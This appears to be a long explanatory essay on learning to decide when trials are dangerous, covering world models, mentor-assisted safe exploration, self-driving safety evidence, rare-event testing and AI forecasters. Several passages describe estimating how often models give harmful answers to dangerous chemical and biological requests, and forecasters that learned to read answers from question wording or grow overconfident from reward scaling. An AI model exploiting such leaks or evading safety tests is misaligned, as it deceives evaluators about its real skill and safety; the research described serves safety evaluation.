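V(π, M) is the real value of policy π, and V(π, M̂) is its value in the simulator. The opponent searches for the policy with the largest gap between the two, and training then corrects the simulator for that policy. The paper proves that finding this policy is an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem where the reward at each step is the simulator's error.

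A simulator trained this way can ignore details that don't affect any decision, such as static on a television in the background. In control tasks, the method made predictions 1.5 to 2.2 times more accurate in the regions that mattered for planning. Policies trained only in the simulator came close to the best possible performance on the real task.

The contest still needs real evidence about the policies the opponent finds, because the formula includes their real value. A robot can usually try a strange movement to see whether the simulator is right. But with an epidemic model, the opponent might pick reopening everything at the peak of infections, and no government would try that to check a model. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* points out that the model used to train a policy can't also certify it, because training has already selected for the errors the check would have to detect.

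Another way to reduce errors is to have the model predict less. *Look Back* (Kim, Abbasov and colleagues, 2026) starts from a real event and predicts how it would have changed under another action. A ministry might take last winter's epidemic, with its actual weather and virus, and estimate the effect of closing schools two weeks earlier. If 5,000 people died and the model predicts 4,000 deaths with the earlier closure, the estimated effect of the delay is 1,000 deaths, whether the virus was mild or severe.

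Kim and colleagues show that when the world's own changes are harder to predict than the effects of an action, these models are easier to learn than ordinary ones. They also lead to better policies in such cases, because the learner can separate the effect of its action from luck. This could help people learn more from a single epidemic. But nobody can observe the altered history, so the ministry would still need other evidence that 4,000 was about right.

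### Options nobody has tried

A planner that overrates an action will try it and discover the mistake, but it may never discover that it has underrated an action, because it won't try it. For example, a board that underrates mergers and turns them all down may never learn that it was wrong.

*On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* (2026) gives a simple example. Everyone has always chosen the familiar option, which scores ½. The untried option scores 1 in a good world and 0 in a bad one, and the records are identical in both. A learner that chooses the untried option with probability p loses, on average, (1 − p)/2 in the good world and p/2 in the bad one, relative to the best option. The larger of these losses is at least ¼, and it equals ¼ only when p = ½. A learner that copies past choices loses ½ in the good world.

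A thousand years of the same records would not reduce these losses, but a single trial of the new option would remove them by showing which world the learner was in. If outcomes depended partly on luck, the learner would need more than one trial.

Even a government that changes its measures constantly can have this problem, if it always changes them by the same rule. *Polylogarithmic Regret via Certainty Equivalence in Degenerate LQR* (2026) explains why, for a standard control problem. Suppose that x is this week's number of infections and u the strength of the restrictions, and that next week's number is

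ax − bu

Suppose next week's infections are ax − bu, where x is this week's infections and u is the strictness of the government's restrictions. The government always sets u to 0.5x, and infections halve every week. This is consistent with a and b both being 1, but also with a being 1.5 and b being 2. Without restrictions, infections would stay level in the first case and grow by 50% a week in the second, reaching about five times the starting number after four weeks. The government can therefore predict every week's figures perfectly under its current rule and still not know what would happen if it reopened. Relaxing the rule slightly for a week or two would help it find out.

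Ignorance of this kind sometimes does little harm. The same paper shows that, in a special case where using some controls carries no penalty, a system that always acts on its best estimate loses very little, even though it may never fully learn how the world responds.

Finding out what went wrong is also difficult. *Dual-Frontier* (2026) proves that a model can be exactly right about everything an agent does, with all of the uncertainty in actions the agent hasn't tried. In the paper's example, watching the agent never reveals whether its losses come from a bad model or bad planning, and in the worst case an observer does no better than chance. Intervening can recover the missing information.

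An experiment in *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026) measured how much it helps to choose actions for what they reveal. A program had to identify hidden rules in a simulated environment. When it acted at random, it never identified two of the five rules within its budget, because their effects appeared only in conditions that random actions rarely produced. When it chose the action that would best distinguish the remaining candidates, it identified the rules after an average of 11.2 steps. A program that already knew the answer and only had to eliminate the alternatives was at most about one step faster.

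### Strategists that are well calibrated and stuck

In game theory, a self-confirming equilibrium is a situation where everyone's beliefs fit what they see but may be wrong about what they don't see. Battigalli in 1987, and Fudenberg and Levine in 1993, introduced the concept independently. According to *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026), less informative feedback allows more of these equilibria because it rules out fewer mistaken beliefs. More risk-averse players can also get stuck in more of them.

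*When Artificial Intelligence Does Strategy*, a paper in *Strategy Science*, applies this idea to companies that leave their strategy to AI systems. In its mathematical model, each firm has an AI agent with a catalogue of possibly trillions of business models. The agent predicts the results of each one over a limited period, chooses the one it expects to be most valuable, and learns from what happens. It never sees the results of the business models it rejected.

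The agents experiment at first, but the paper proves that they eventually stop. Their predictions about their own choices become nearly perfect, and each choice is the best one if the agent's beliefs are right. Better business models may remain unexplored in the catalogue because early estimates of their value were too low.

Calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, is therefore weak evidence that a strategist has chosen well. A firm could find no fault in ten years of its agent's forecasts and still be missing the best strategy. This is worrying because firms are likely to give more authority to agents that forecast well. *Can AI Do Strategy?*, the introduction to the same special issue, predicts that AI will enter strategy where its performance is easiest to measure, rather than where the work needs the deepest reasoning. It treats judging actions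 a firm has never taken as harder than estimating the effects of familiar ones. Apple faced the harder task when it reasoned from its success with phone chips that it should design its own laptop chips.

In *When Artificial Intelligence Does Strategy*, human managers can restart the search by adding a new business model to the catalogue. They have little reason to do so if profits are already high, so a successful firm may stay stuck longer than a struggling one. The paper assumes that people can think of business models outside the catalogue and that the agents can't add them deliberately, so it doesn't establish that people are better at this. Its agents don't represent current practice either, since the paper says that no known AI system handles a firm's strategy from beginning to end. It adds that organisations run entirely by people can get stuck in the same way.

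### Which experiments help, and who can afford them

One remedy is to try an option that the model rates second or third, but a learner can learn more from each trial by choosing an option for which rival explanations predict different results. *Memento 3* (2026) has an AI system keep several world models, each of which reproduces everything the system has observed. Those observations therefore can't show which model is right, and rewording a single model doesn't help either. In the infection example, the two explanations predict the same results for every week under the old rule but different results for a week with weaker restrictions, so the learner should test a week with weaker restrictions.

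A good model can greatly reduce the losses from such trials. *Learning to bid and bundle* (2026) simulated an online shop over 500 seasons and measured how much revenue different learners lost compared with one that had correct information from the start. In the main test, a learner that had a model of customer demand and sometimes experimented deliberately lost about 25 units, while a standard reinforcement-learning method without a model lost more than 49,000. The best learner lost about 11. It acted on its model without deliberate experiments, and its ordinary bids already produced the clicks needed to correct the model. A business like this may therefore have little need for deliberate experiments.

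Whether an experiment is worthwhile depends heavily on how often the decision will come up again. Suppose a firm's usual strategy earns 10 each time, and it thinks an untried strategy has a 90% chance of earning 7 and a 10% chance of earning 15. One trial would earn 7.8 on average, which is 2.2 less than usual. If the new strategy turns out to be better, the firm gains 5 on every later decision. Since the chance of that is 10%, the expected gain is 0.5 per later decision, and the trial is worthwhile only if at least five more decisions follow. A shop that decides every season would make five more decisions in little more than a year, while a government that faces a comparable epidemic every 20 years would need a century.

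*When is statistical evidence strong enough?* (2026) treats data collection as the same kind of trade-off. In its analysis, a correct decision incurs no loss, a wrong one incurs a loss equal to the full difference between the options, and collecting more data adds a further loss. Waiting also causes a loss, even when nobody takes a new risk. *Separating active irradiation from passive outcome learning in radiotherapy* (2026) points out that a doctor who watches one more patient on the standard treatment has missed a chance to give that patient a better one.

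An experiment can also measure something slightly different from what matters for the decision. For example, competitors may ignore a firm's test of a product in one city but respond to the national launch. Jiang, Tang and Zhang (2026), in *Experimentation and Commitment under Reward Shifts*, studied learners that test several options and must then commit to one whose reward may change afterwards. A learner could achieve the best possible worst-case rate of loss by deciding in advance how much of the testing period to reserve for choosing the final option. Adjusting that share as results came in did not improve the rate.

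Governments could learn from one another's trials, but this may work less well than running their own. *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (2026) asked people to find which objects together produced an effect. Those who chose their own tests and saw the results identified the objects with an accuracy of 0.69, compared with 0.45 for those who only watched. A third group planned tests but saw the results of someone else's tests, and scored 0.12. A ministry that had prepared its own study and then received a neighbour's data might be in a similar position to this third group.

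A government that wants to know whether an AI planner would do better than its ministers also faces the difficulty that it sees the result of only the plan it follows. *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals* (2026) proves that a test can identify the better of two decision-makers in such cases, but only by making the decisions somewhat worse.

Some decisions can be tried on a small scale first because they divide into parts. One region can reopen its schools a week early, and a company can buy a small competitor before a large one. But an army can't try an invasion in one province without alerting the enemy, and a government learns little from closing one district's schools about what happens when every parent in the country has to stay at home. Sometimes even one trial is too dangerous. If the score of 0 in the example of the two worlds stood for a nuclear exchange, no responsible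 government would run the single trial that would settle the question. It would have to decide from its model and from evidence about the parts of the problem it could test safely.

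## Avoiding disasters that have never been experienced

A government has to judge which of its actions might cause a nuclear exchange, but it can't learn this by trial and error because it can't risk even one. Learning theorists have shown that a system that tries everything will eventually destroy itself. Much of the practical work on estimating the risk of unseen events concerns self-driving cars, whose makers need evidence that the cars rarely kill people before the cars have driven far enough to provide it.

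### Why a thorough learner destroys itself

In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) examined "asymptotically optimal" systems, which are guaranteed to eventually do as well as anyone could from the same position, in any world whose behaviour a computer could calculate.

Such a system can never give up on an action for good. However often the action has disappointed, there is a conceivable world in which one more attempt would bring the highest possible reward forever, and everything the system has seen so far fits that world too. To keep its guarantee, it has to go on trying. If each attempt has at least a probability ε of destroying the system, its chance of surviving k attempts is at most

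(1 − ε)ᵏ

With a 1% risk per attempt, the chance of surviving 500 attempts is about 0.7%. Because the attempts never end, the system is certain to destroy itself unless it becomes unable to, which Cohen and colleagues call being "incapacitated". The proof assumes that the real world doesn't offer close to the maximum reward forever. A system that has fallen into a trap still counts as optimal, because nothing it could do from inside the trap would be better.

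A learner can avoid a disaster it has never experienced if it accepts that it may miss an opportunity. One of the three researchers recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried, but it bothered him that he might be missing a huge opportunity.

In one numerical example, a system chooses between a familiar action that always gives a reward of ½ and another that gives nothing until some unknown step, then 1 every time after that. There is a 50% chance that the second action never starts giving rewards. Trying it at the first step raises the system's expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875. After a failure at step 100, however, the chance that it will ever give a reward is below 1%, and another attempt would reduce the expected value to 0.46 or less. A system that maximises its expected reward therefore stops trying the second action, even though that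 action might start giving rewards at step 200.

### Asking someone who already knows

Cohen and colleagues also designed an idealised system, Mentee, that leaves all its exploration to a mentor. It hands decisions to the mentor more often when the result is likely to be more informative. They proved that its performance eventually at least matches the mentor's, while its chance of handing over a decision falls to zero. The mentor has to be safe but need not be an expert. Cohen and colleagues prefer a mentor who acts to one who only vetoes bad ideas, because people may avoid some dangerous plans only for being complicated and unfamiliar, and might not recognise the danger if a system proposed one.

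Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, worked out when a system can stop asking for help so often. In each round, the system sees a situation and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it what to do. It never observes how risky its action was. If μₜ is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in round t, the chance of avoiding it throughout T rounds is

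μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T

An action that is 99.9% safe in every round therefore gives only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 rounds.

The main assumption is that the mentor's advice carries over to similar situations. If two situations are a distance d apart, using the advice for one in the other reduces the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most Ld, where L is a fixed number. For example, good advice for an influenza outbreak in a city of 1 million people should be almost as safe in a city of 1.1 million.

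This assumption alone isn't enough. Suppose that situations fall into 10,000 groups, that knowing the safe action in one group doesn't help identify it in another, and that the system asks the mentor 1,000 questions in a million rounds. The system has to guess in at least 9,000 groups and will be wrong in about half of them. In Plaut and colleagues' construction, with L equal to 1, each wrong action has only about a 1 in 40,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. But the system acts wrongly about 450,000 times, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000, even if the mentor is perfectly safe.

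They therefore also assume that the mentor follows a rule from a known family that is simple enough to learn from examples. Their system tries to learn which rule the mentor follows, and occasionally asks a question at random to check. It also asks before taking an action if the current situation is too far from every earlier one in which the mentor recommended that action. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the extra risk of catastrophe compared with the mentor is at most T^(−1/(2n+1)), and the number of questions is at most T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), where n is the number of features that describe a situation.

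As the number of rounds T grows, the extra risk and the share of rounds in which the system asks a question both fall to zero. With one feature and a million rounds, the system asks in about 10% of rounds and the extra risk is about 1%. With ten features, it asks in about 72% of rounds and the limit on the extra risk is 52%, which is too high to be a useful guarantee. Reducing that limit to 1% would take 10⁴² rounds. These are worst-case limits, and real systems may do much better, but a government facing ten epidemics would ask about seven times even with one feature, so it would still depend on help for most of them.

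In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) extended the result to systems that must earn a high reward as well as stay safe. Some actions in their setting are irreversible, and nobody resets the system after a mistake. They compared the system's performance with what the mentor would have achieved from the same starting point, so a system that makes an irreversible mistake can't count as successful merely because it does its best afterwards.

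The guarantees depend on how good the mentor is. Plaut, Zhu and Russell suggest that if no mentor is almost always safe, it may be better to avoid the application altogether. A company can do this with a robot surgeon by not building one. But a government has to deal with an epidemic when it comes, and the most experienced person it can ask may have managed only one.

### How many miles would prove a car safe

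One of Plaut and colleagues' examples of a mentor is a human driver who can take over a self-driving car in an emergency. A company that removes that driver needs other evidence that the car is safe.

In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) estimated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to provide enough evidence of their safety. When safety was measured by deaths and injuries, the distance was hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions. The fleets of the time would have needed decades, and sometimes hundreds of years, to drive that far.

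Human drivers in America cause roughly one death per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a fleet of self-driving cars would have to drive about 300 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it is no worse. Measuring its death rate to within 20% would require about 96 deaths, or 9.6 billion miles at the human rate. Any substantial change to the software could make some of those miles irrelevant.

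By February 2026, Waymo's cars had driven nearly 200 million miles without a human driver (Waymo, 2026). At the average American rate of about 1.9 crashes per million miles, people would have had about 380 crashes over that distance, so even a modest difference in crash rates should be detectable. But they would have caused only about two deaths, so a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have about a 14% chance of causing none.

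These calculations ignore everything except the miles. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, describes research on how much driving adds to the confidence engineers already had, which found that the effect depends heavily on that earlier confidence. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* still concludes that strong claims are hard to prove. Suppose that a car causes either one death per billion miles or one per 10 million, and that it has driven 10 million miles without a death. Engineers who began with a 10% estimate of the chance that it had the higher death rate should now lower that estimate to 4%, while those who began at 50% should lower theirs to 27%. The company has to justify the starting figure with evidence about brakes, sensors and software.

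### Why rare events are hard to learn from

A long record also contains very little to train on. *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2024) describes this problem and explains that it gets worse as a car becomes safer, because the car then has fewer dangerous events to learn from.

A neural network learns by using batches of examples to estimate how to change its parameters. If only dangerous moments contain useful information, the other moments mostly add random noise to the estimate. Liu and Feng prove that, under simplifying assumptions, including the ordinary moments multiplies the variance of the estimate by at least 1/p, where p is the share of moments that are dangerous. If one moment in 10,000 is dangerous, the variance is at least 10,000 times as high. They say that existing methods for unbalanced data usually handle ratios below about 1,000 to 1, while ratios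 in safety-critical driving often exceed a million to 1.

They suggest making better use of dangerous examples, building systems that generalise and reason better, and preventing dangerous situations from arising, for example with roadside sensors that can detect what the car can't. To support the case for better reasoning, they point out that people typically learn to drive in less than 100 hours. Tech Brew (2026) quotes a similar industry claim that a system relying on rote memory needs hundreds of millions of miles, but one that understands people's behaviour needs far less data. Better reasoning may reduce the data needed for learning, but it doesn't reduce the number of miles needed to check the result, because a car that learned in 100 hours could still have a fault that appears once in 100 million miles.

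### Making the rare event common

Testers can save an enormous number of trials by making dangerous situations more frequent than they really are, then correcting for this afterwards. Statisticians call this importance sampling. If an accident happens in a fraction p of trials, a tester who wants a standard error of 10% of the true rate needs

n = (1 − p) ÷ (0.1² × p)

For an accident that happens once in 10,000 trips, this is about a million trips. If a simulator makes the same accident happen in a tenth of trips, the tester needs only 900, provided that each accident receives the right weight. The weight is

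P(x) ÷ q(x)

where P(x) is how often the sequence of events x occurs in reality and q(x) is how often it occurs in the test.

Suppose the car has an accident only if a child runs out from behind a parked van, and it then hits the child one time in ten. If a child runs out on one trip in 1,000, the real accident rate is 1 in 10,000. In the simulator, a child runs out on every trip, so the car has about 90 accidents in 900 trips. Each accident has a weight of 1/1,000, so the estimated rate is 90 × 0.001 ÷ 900, or 1 in 10,000, which matches the real rate.

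If children really run out on one trip in 100, the correct weight is 1/100 and the true accident rate is 1 in 1,000. A tester who still believed the old figure would underestimate the danger tenfold. Simulating a million more trips would reduce the random error in the estimate but would not correct this mistake.

The tester therefore needs to observe real streets. If children run out on 1 in 1,000 trips, measuring that rate with the same 10% error takes about 100,000 trips. Measuring the accident rate directly takes a million trips and requires accidents to happen. The method works well when a disaster requires a fairly common condition that people can count safely. It helps less with a war, because the weights depend on how often a leader will misread a radar warning during a crisis, and nobody knows that frequency.

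Weights also become unstable when a test changes the probabilities of many small events. If the test makes each of 100 independent movements by other drivers 10% more likely than in reality, the whole sequence becomes about 13,800 times more likely. A few sequences with unusually large weights can then dominate the estimate.

*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023), published in *Nature*, used records of ordinary driving to build simulated traffic. It then trained some of the cars around the test vehicle to make dangerous manoeuvres at critical moments. At other times, those cars drove normally. The training used only moments when a crash was possible, which meant discarding 99.3% of the time steps in one experiment. An otherwise identical method failed to learn when it used every time step.

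In the basic experiment, a simulated self-driving car drove 400 metres along a two-lane road.

| | Ordinary simulated traffic | Traffic with trained cars |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes per test, before weighting | 1 in 6.3 million | 1 in 312 |
| Tests needed for the chosen precision | 190 million | 91,000 |

After weighting, the two kinds of traffic gave the same crash rate. The trained cars made crashes about 20,000 times more common, but cut the number of tests needed by a factor of only about 2,100, because the weights varied. Feng and colleagues also put a real self-driving car on two test tracks, surrounded by simulated vehicles that it detected as if they were physically present. Across their experiments, testing was 1,000 to 100,000 times faster.

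The researchers call their estimates unbiased, meaning that the results agree on average with those from ordinary simulated traffic. They take that traffic to represent the real world because they built it from driving records. But if the records omit a kind of behaviour, both sets of results will omit it too and will still agree. Liu and Feng, who worked on the *Nature* study, warn more generally that inaccurate simulations of other drivers can make a car look safer or more dangerous than it is.

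### Scenes that no car has met

Waymo's newest simulator, the Waymo World Model, uses knowledge from outside driving. It was announced in February 2026 and is built on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that learned from a very large and varied collection of videos and generates interactive three-dimensional scenes. Waymo trained it further to produce what the cars' cameras and lidar, which measures distances with laser light, would detect. Ordinary videos contain no lidar data.

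Waymo's examples include a tornado, an elephant in the road, a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture and a lorry facing the wrong way. Engineers can describe a scene in words, move the other road users, or convert a video from an ordinary dashboard camera. They can also replay a recorded journey and have the car act differently, for example by driving on where it originally gave way. These replays resemble the altered histories in *Look Back*.

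Timothy B. Lee objected that a realistic simulator needs real data about the thing it simulates. Other people's videos can supply some of that data, so Waymo can simulate an elephant its cars have never met if enough people have filmed one. However, the videos probably contain much more about what elephants look like than about how they react to a driverless taxi. Waymo says the simulations prepare its cars for some of the rarest situations, but its announcement included no benchmark results, so it doesn't show how closely the simulated scenes match real ones or whether practising in them reduced crashes.

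Generating a scene also doesn't tell engineers how often it occurs. If a car hits the simulated elephant, they have found a fault they can try to fix, which is useful even if they don't know how often elephants appear on roads. But they can't convert a thousand such tests into a crash rate without that frequency. They may also spend months on elephants while a more ordinary problem, such as low sun on a wet road, causes far more deaths.

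### Extrapolating from near misses

A record without disasters can still help estimate how often they will happen if it contains near misses of varying severity. Suppose that in 10,000 trips a car came within three seconds of a collision 400 times, within two seconds 40 times and within one second 4 times. Near misses become ten times rarer with each second closer to a collision. If this pattern continues to zero seconds, the car would average 0.4 collisions per 10,000 trips, or one in 25,000, so a record of this length would usually contain none.

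The number of aircraft that came within three seconds of a possible collision at John F. Kennedy airport would give one point on such a line. An analyst would need counts at several distances to find its slope. Near misses can also be scarce. Henry Liu, quoted by the University of Michigan (2023), says that both accidents and near misses are very rare in the real world.

The extrapolation assumes that collisions differ from near misses only in how close the cars come. Drivers brake hardest in the last second, so the line may overestimate how often they collide. But a driver who never sees the other car doesn't brake at all, and may drive for years without a near miss before a fatal crash, so counting near misses would give almost no warning of that kind of failure.

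*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) tested this kind of extrapolation on AI models. A company may test a model with a thousand questions before release, and people may then ask it billions. A model that refuses a dangerous request in every test may still answer one in a million. Jones and colleagues therefore estimated the probability that the model would give a harmful answer to each request. This measures how close the model came to failing even when it refused.

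Extreme-value theory describes how the largest values in a sample behave as the sample grows. Jones and colleagues convert each probability into a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

and assume that beyond a certain point, the highest score expected rises by the same amount each time the number of requests increases tenfold. They fit a straight line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it. Suppose, for illustration, that the worst of 100 requests has a probability of 1 in a million and the worst of 1,000 has a probability of 1 in 10,000. The method then predicts the rest of this table.

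| Number of requests | Probability of a harmful answer to the worst one |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | about 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | about 1 in 60 |

They tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Using 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, they came within a factor of ten of the true probability in 86% of cases. Across all the sample sizes in that experiment, they came that close in 72% of cases. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores. Underestimates are worse than overestimates here because they can lead a company to release an unsafe model.

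Accuracy to within a factor of ten is useful for deciding whether a danger deserves attention, but not for distinguishing a risk of 1 in 1,000 from one of 1 in 5,000. The forecasts also depend on the particular test set, since they use only ten of its scores. The experiments stopped at a thousandfold increase in requests because checking a forecast for a billion requests would have been too expensive. Jones and colleagues are extrapolating when they expect the method to work at larger scales.

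They also assume that requests after release resemble those in the test, and didn't study what happens when the two differ. People who want harmful answers will probably adapt their requests to exploit the model's weaknesses, as the programs that beat KataGo at Go exploited its weaknesses.

The method requires asking a model the same question many times and measuring the probability of an unsafe answer, even when the model usually answers safely. Historians can't rerun the Cuban missile crisis to find out how close it came to nuclear war. They can rank real crises by how dangerous each seemed, but the ranking depends on their judgement, and there are few crises to extrapolate from.

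### Failures missing from the model

Importance sampling can't correct for an accident that never occurs in the test, because there are no samples of it to reweight. If the simulated streets contain children and vans but no sinkholes, the estimated risk from sinkholes is zero. Extrapolating from near misses has a similar limit when a new type of failure produces none.

Asking for help in unfamiliar situations looks more promising because the system doesn't need a list of possible disasters, but it must detect that a situation is unlike earlier ones, and some of the worst situations look familiar. In the skyscraper fire with damaged heat shielding that Kahneman and Klein describe, a system that compared fires by their smoke, temperature and height might have found plenty of similar ones and not asked for help. Adding features could help it detect more differences, but somebody would have to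 know that heat shielding mattered, and every added feature weakens the guarantee in Plaut and colleagues' formula.

Real experience limits how common unimagined failures can be, since a sinkhole can open under a car whether or not an engineer has considered it, but the limit is loose. Suppose a company calculates that all the failures on its list would together cause one death in 10 billion miles, and its cars have driven 200 million miles without a death. At the 95% confidence level, unlisted failures could still cause 150 times as many deaths per mile as everything on the list.

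Even that calculation treats the miles as independent trials, which they aren't if a single event can affect every car at once. During a citywide power cut, thousands of cars with the same software might meet dead traffic lights and make the same mistake. For a failure like this, the number of trials is closer to the number of days than the number of miles. After three years without such a failure, the 95% upper limit on its rate would be about one a year, however many cars the company had on the road.

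## Training forecasters on questions that resolve soon

A health minister can't practise managing epidemics, but she can practise estimating how likely events are. She might estimate the chance that hospital admissions will double by the end of the month, or that a neighbouring country will close its border, and see within weeks what happened. Decisions about an epidemic depend on many such estimates, and she can practise making them without doing harm as long as nobody acts on the wrong ones.

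An AI model can practise on questions that have already been resolved. A language model learns from text collected up to a certain date, so it doesn't know what happened later. Developers can ask it last year's questions, give it only the news available at the time, and tell it the result immediately. They can also reset the model and repeat a question with different instructions, which, as Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* points out, nobody can do with a human forecaster. Developers can therefore use thousands of past events to train the model's judgement without having it make any decisions.

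### Scoring a forecast

The usual measure of a forecast is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950. For a yes-or-no question it is

(p − y)²

where p is the stated probability, and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the minister gives a 70% chance that admissions will double. If they do, her score is 0.3², or 0.09. If they don't, it is 0.7², or 0.49. Lower scores are better, and someone who says 50% every time always scores 0.25.

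The score rewards honesty. If the real chance of the event is q, the expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first term on the right is zero only when the forecaster states the real chance. If that chance is 70%, saying 70% gives an average score of 0.21, saying 90% gives 0.25, and saying 100% gives 0.30. No forecaster can avoid the second term, which is larger for less predictable events, so scores on different sets of questions are hard to compare.

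One forecast is weak evidence of skill, since events with a 70% chance fail to happen 30% of the time. Researchers therefore average the score over hundreds of questions. They often measure calibration separately by sorting the forecasts into ten groups by stated probability, finding the gap in each group between the average stated probability and how often the events happened, and averaging those gaps to get the calibration error.

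### Turning old questions into rewards

Researchers can train a forecaster by reinforcement learning, using the negative Brier score as the reward. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) did this with a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*. Their questions came from Polymarket, a prediction market where traders buy contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so the price serves as the crowd's estimate of the event's probability.

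For each question, the researchers picked a random date before it closed and gave the model headlines from before that date. The model wrote out its reasoning, stated a probability and received its reward, and training made reasoning that earned higher rewards more likely. The model trained on 10,000 market questions and, in a second experiment, on another 100,000 that a language model had generated. The researchers used each question only once because repetition taught the model the outcomes instead of how to forecast them.

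The test used 1,265 later questions, such as whether Apple would launch a phone on a particular day. The trained model's result combines seven forecasts for each question.

| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| Model after training | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Polymarket price | 0.151 | 0.043 |

Training made a small model better at forecasting than o1, a leading model of the time, but closed only about 40% of its performance gap with the market. Turtel and colleagues also simulated buying one contract on every question, on whichever side the model favoured. The trained model would have made $52 on a stake of $433, compared with $39 for o1. Almost all of the profit came from the most uncertain questions, where the market price implied a 40–60% chance. Although the market was better on average, the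 model's forecasts on these questions seem to have reflected something that traders had missed.

The way rewards were scaled had a large effect on calibration. In a common training method, the model attempts each question several times, and the method subtracts the average reward from each attempt's reward, then divides by how much the rewards vary. Suppose an event has a 90% chance of happening, and one attempt forecasts 90% while another forecasts 100%. If the event happens, the 100% forecast scores better by 0.01. If it doesn't, the 100% forecast scores worse by 0.19. The 90% forecast therefore scores better on average. But with two attempts, the division makes every gain and loss the same size, so training favours the 100% forecast, which scores better nine times out of ten, and the model learns to forecast 100%.

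With the division, 39.3% of the model's forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, compared with only 7.9% without it. A ministry would make the same mistake if it promoted the adviser who was most often closer to the truth and ignored how large each adviser's errors were.

### Making questions from the news

Prediction markets have a limited supply of questions because people have to write them. Most also have yes-or-no answers, which a model can often get right with bad reasoning. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) therefore used language models to write questions from about 248,000 news articles. These questions ask for a name or a place, for example who would become prime minister of Ukraine by a certain date. The models wrote about 745,000 candidate questions, of which 52,183 remained after checks for errors, ambiguity and other faults.

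The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on these questions and on 2,000 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting website Metaculus. For open-ended questions, the model gave an answer and its probability q of being right. An adapted Brier score gave it 1 − (1 − q)² for a correct answer and −q² for a wrong one. When the researchers used only this score, the model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence about 40% of the time. Guessing at hard questions earned little reward, since a correct answer given with 5% confidence scores only about 0.1. Adding one point for any correct answer reduced the share of "Unknown" answers to about 4%.

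On 302 questions from May to August 2025, the trained model had a better Brier score than GPT-OSS-120B, which has 15 times as many parameters, though some larger models named the right answer more often. Its calibration also improved on tests of science and general knowledge.

But the skill didn't always carry over. When Chandak and colleagues trained a model only on open-ended questions, it got no better at yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. These two tasks are far more alike than either is to planning a war. In their survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, Xu et al. (2026) also point out that forecasting skill learned from news questions hasn't been tested with real money or in tournaments against experts.

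### How the answers leak

A model doesn't learn to forecast if it can find the answer. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) warn in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that answers can leak in many ways, which makes it hard to trust claims that AI systems match human forecasters. The outcome may be in the text the model was first trained on. A news article with an early publication date may include later updates, and the order of search results can reflect what happened afterwards.

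The wording of a question can also reveal its answer. More than 40% of the questions Chandak and colleagues had selected contained the answer. A model trained on unfiltered questions became worse at forecasting, perhaps because it had learned to look for clues in the wording.

Even the choice of questions can reveal their answers. Suppose a question written in January asks whether a minister will resign by December, and researchers collect resolved questions in June. This question can be in their set only if she has already resigned, because otherwise it would still be open. A model trained on many such questions could learn to answer yes without reading the news.

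Researchers have remedies for most of these leaks. Turtel and colleagues included a test question only if its scheduled closing date had passed when they built the test, and they made sure every test forecast came after the last training question had resolved. They also had another AI model look for news that revealed later events. Chandak's group used fixed monthly copies of news sites instead of a search engine, and excluded articles from the month before each question resolved. Asking only about events that happened after a model's release keeps their outcomes out of its original training text.

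The surest way to prevent answers from leaking is to ask about events that haven't happened yet. *FutureWorld* (2026) trains models on a continuing supply of unresolved questions and rewards them once the results are known. Training must then wait for results again, so this kind of practice also favours questions that resolve soon.

### Learning what to look up

Turtel's and Chandak's models received a fixed selection of news, so they couldn't learn what to look for. Several teams addressed this in 2026. In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had GLM-4.5-Air, a 106-billion-parameter model, search a dated news archive and forecast each event on several dates before it resolved. The model trained on 3,965 forecasting tasks drawn from 1,028 events, all later than its release.

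On 230 later events, the model's Brier score fell from 0.731 to 0.626, and it picked the right outcome 50.5% of the time, up from 41.6%. These scores are higher than Turtel's because many questions had more than two possible answers, and the Brier score adds up the squared errors for all of them. Giving every outcome the same probability would have scored 0.771, so the untrained model was only slightly better than that. Ye and colleagues tested which part of the work had improved and found that the trained model both gathered better evidence and estimated probabilities better from it.

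Forecasting an event on four dates gives a model more practice, but the event still has only one outcome to learn from. The training events also all came from the same seven months. A war or market crash in that period would have affected many of them at once, and a model could learn to expect such surprises too often.

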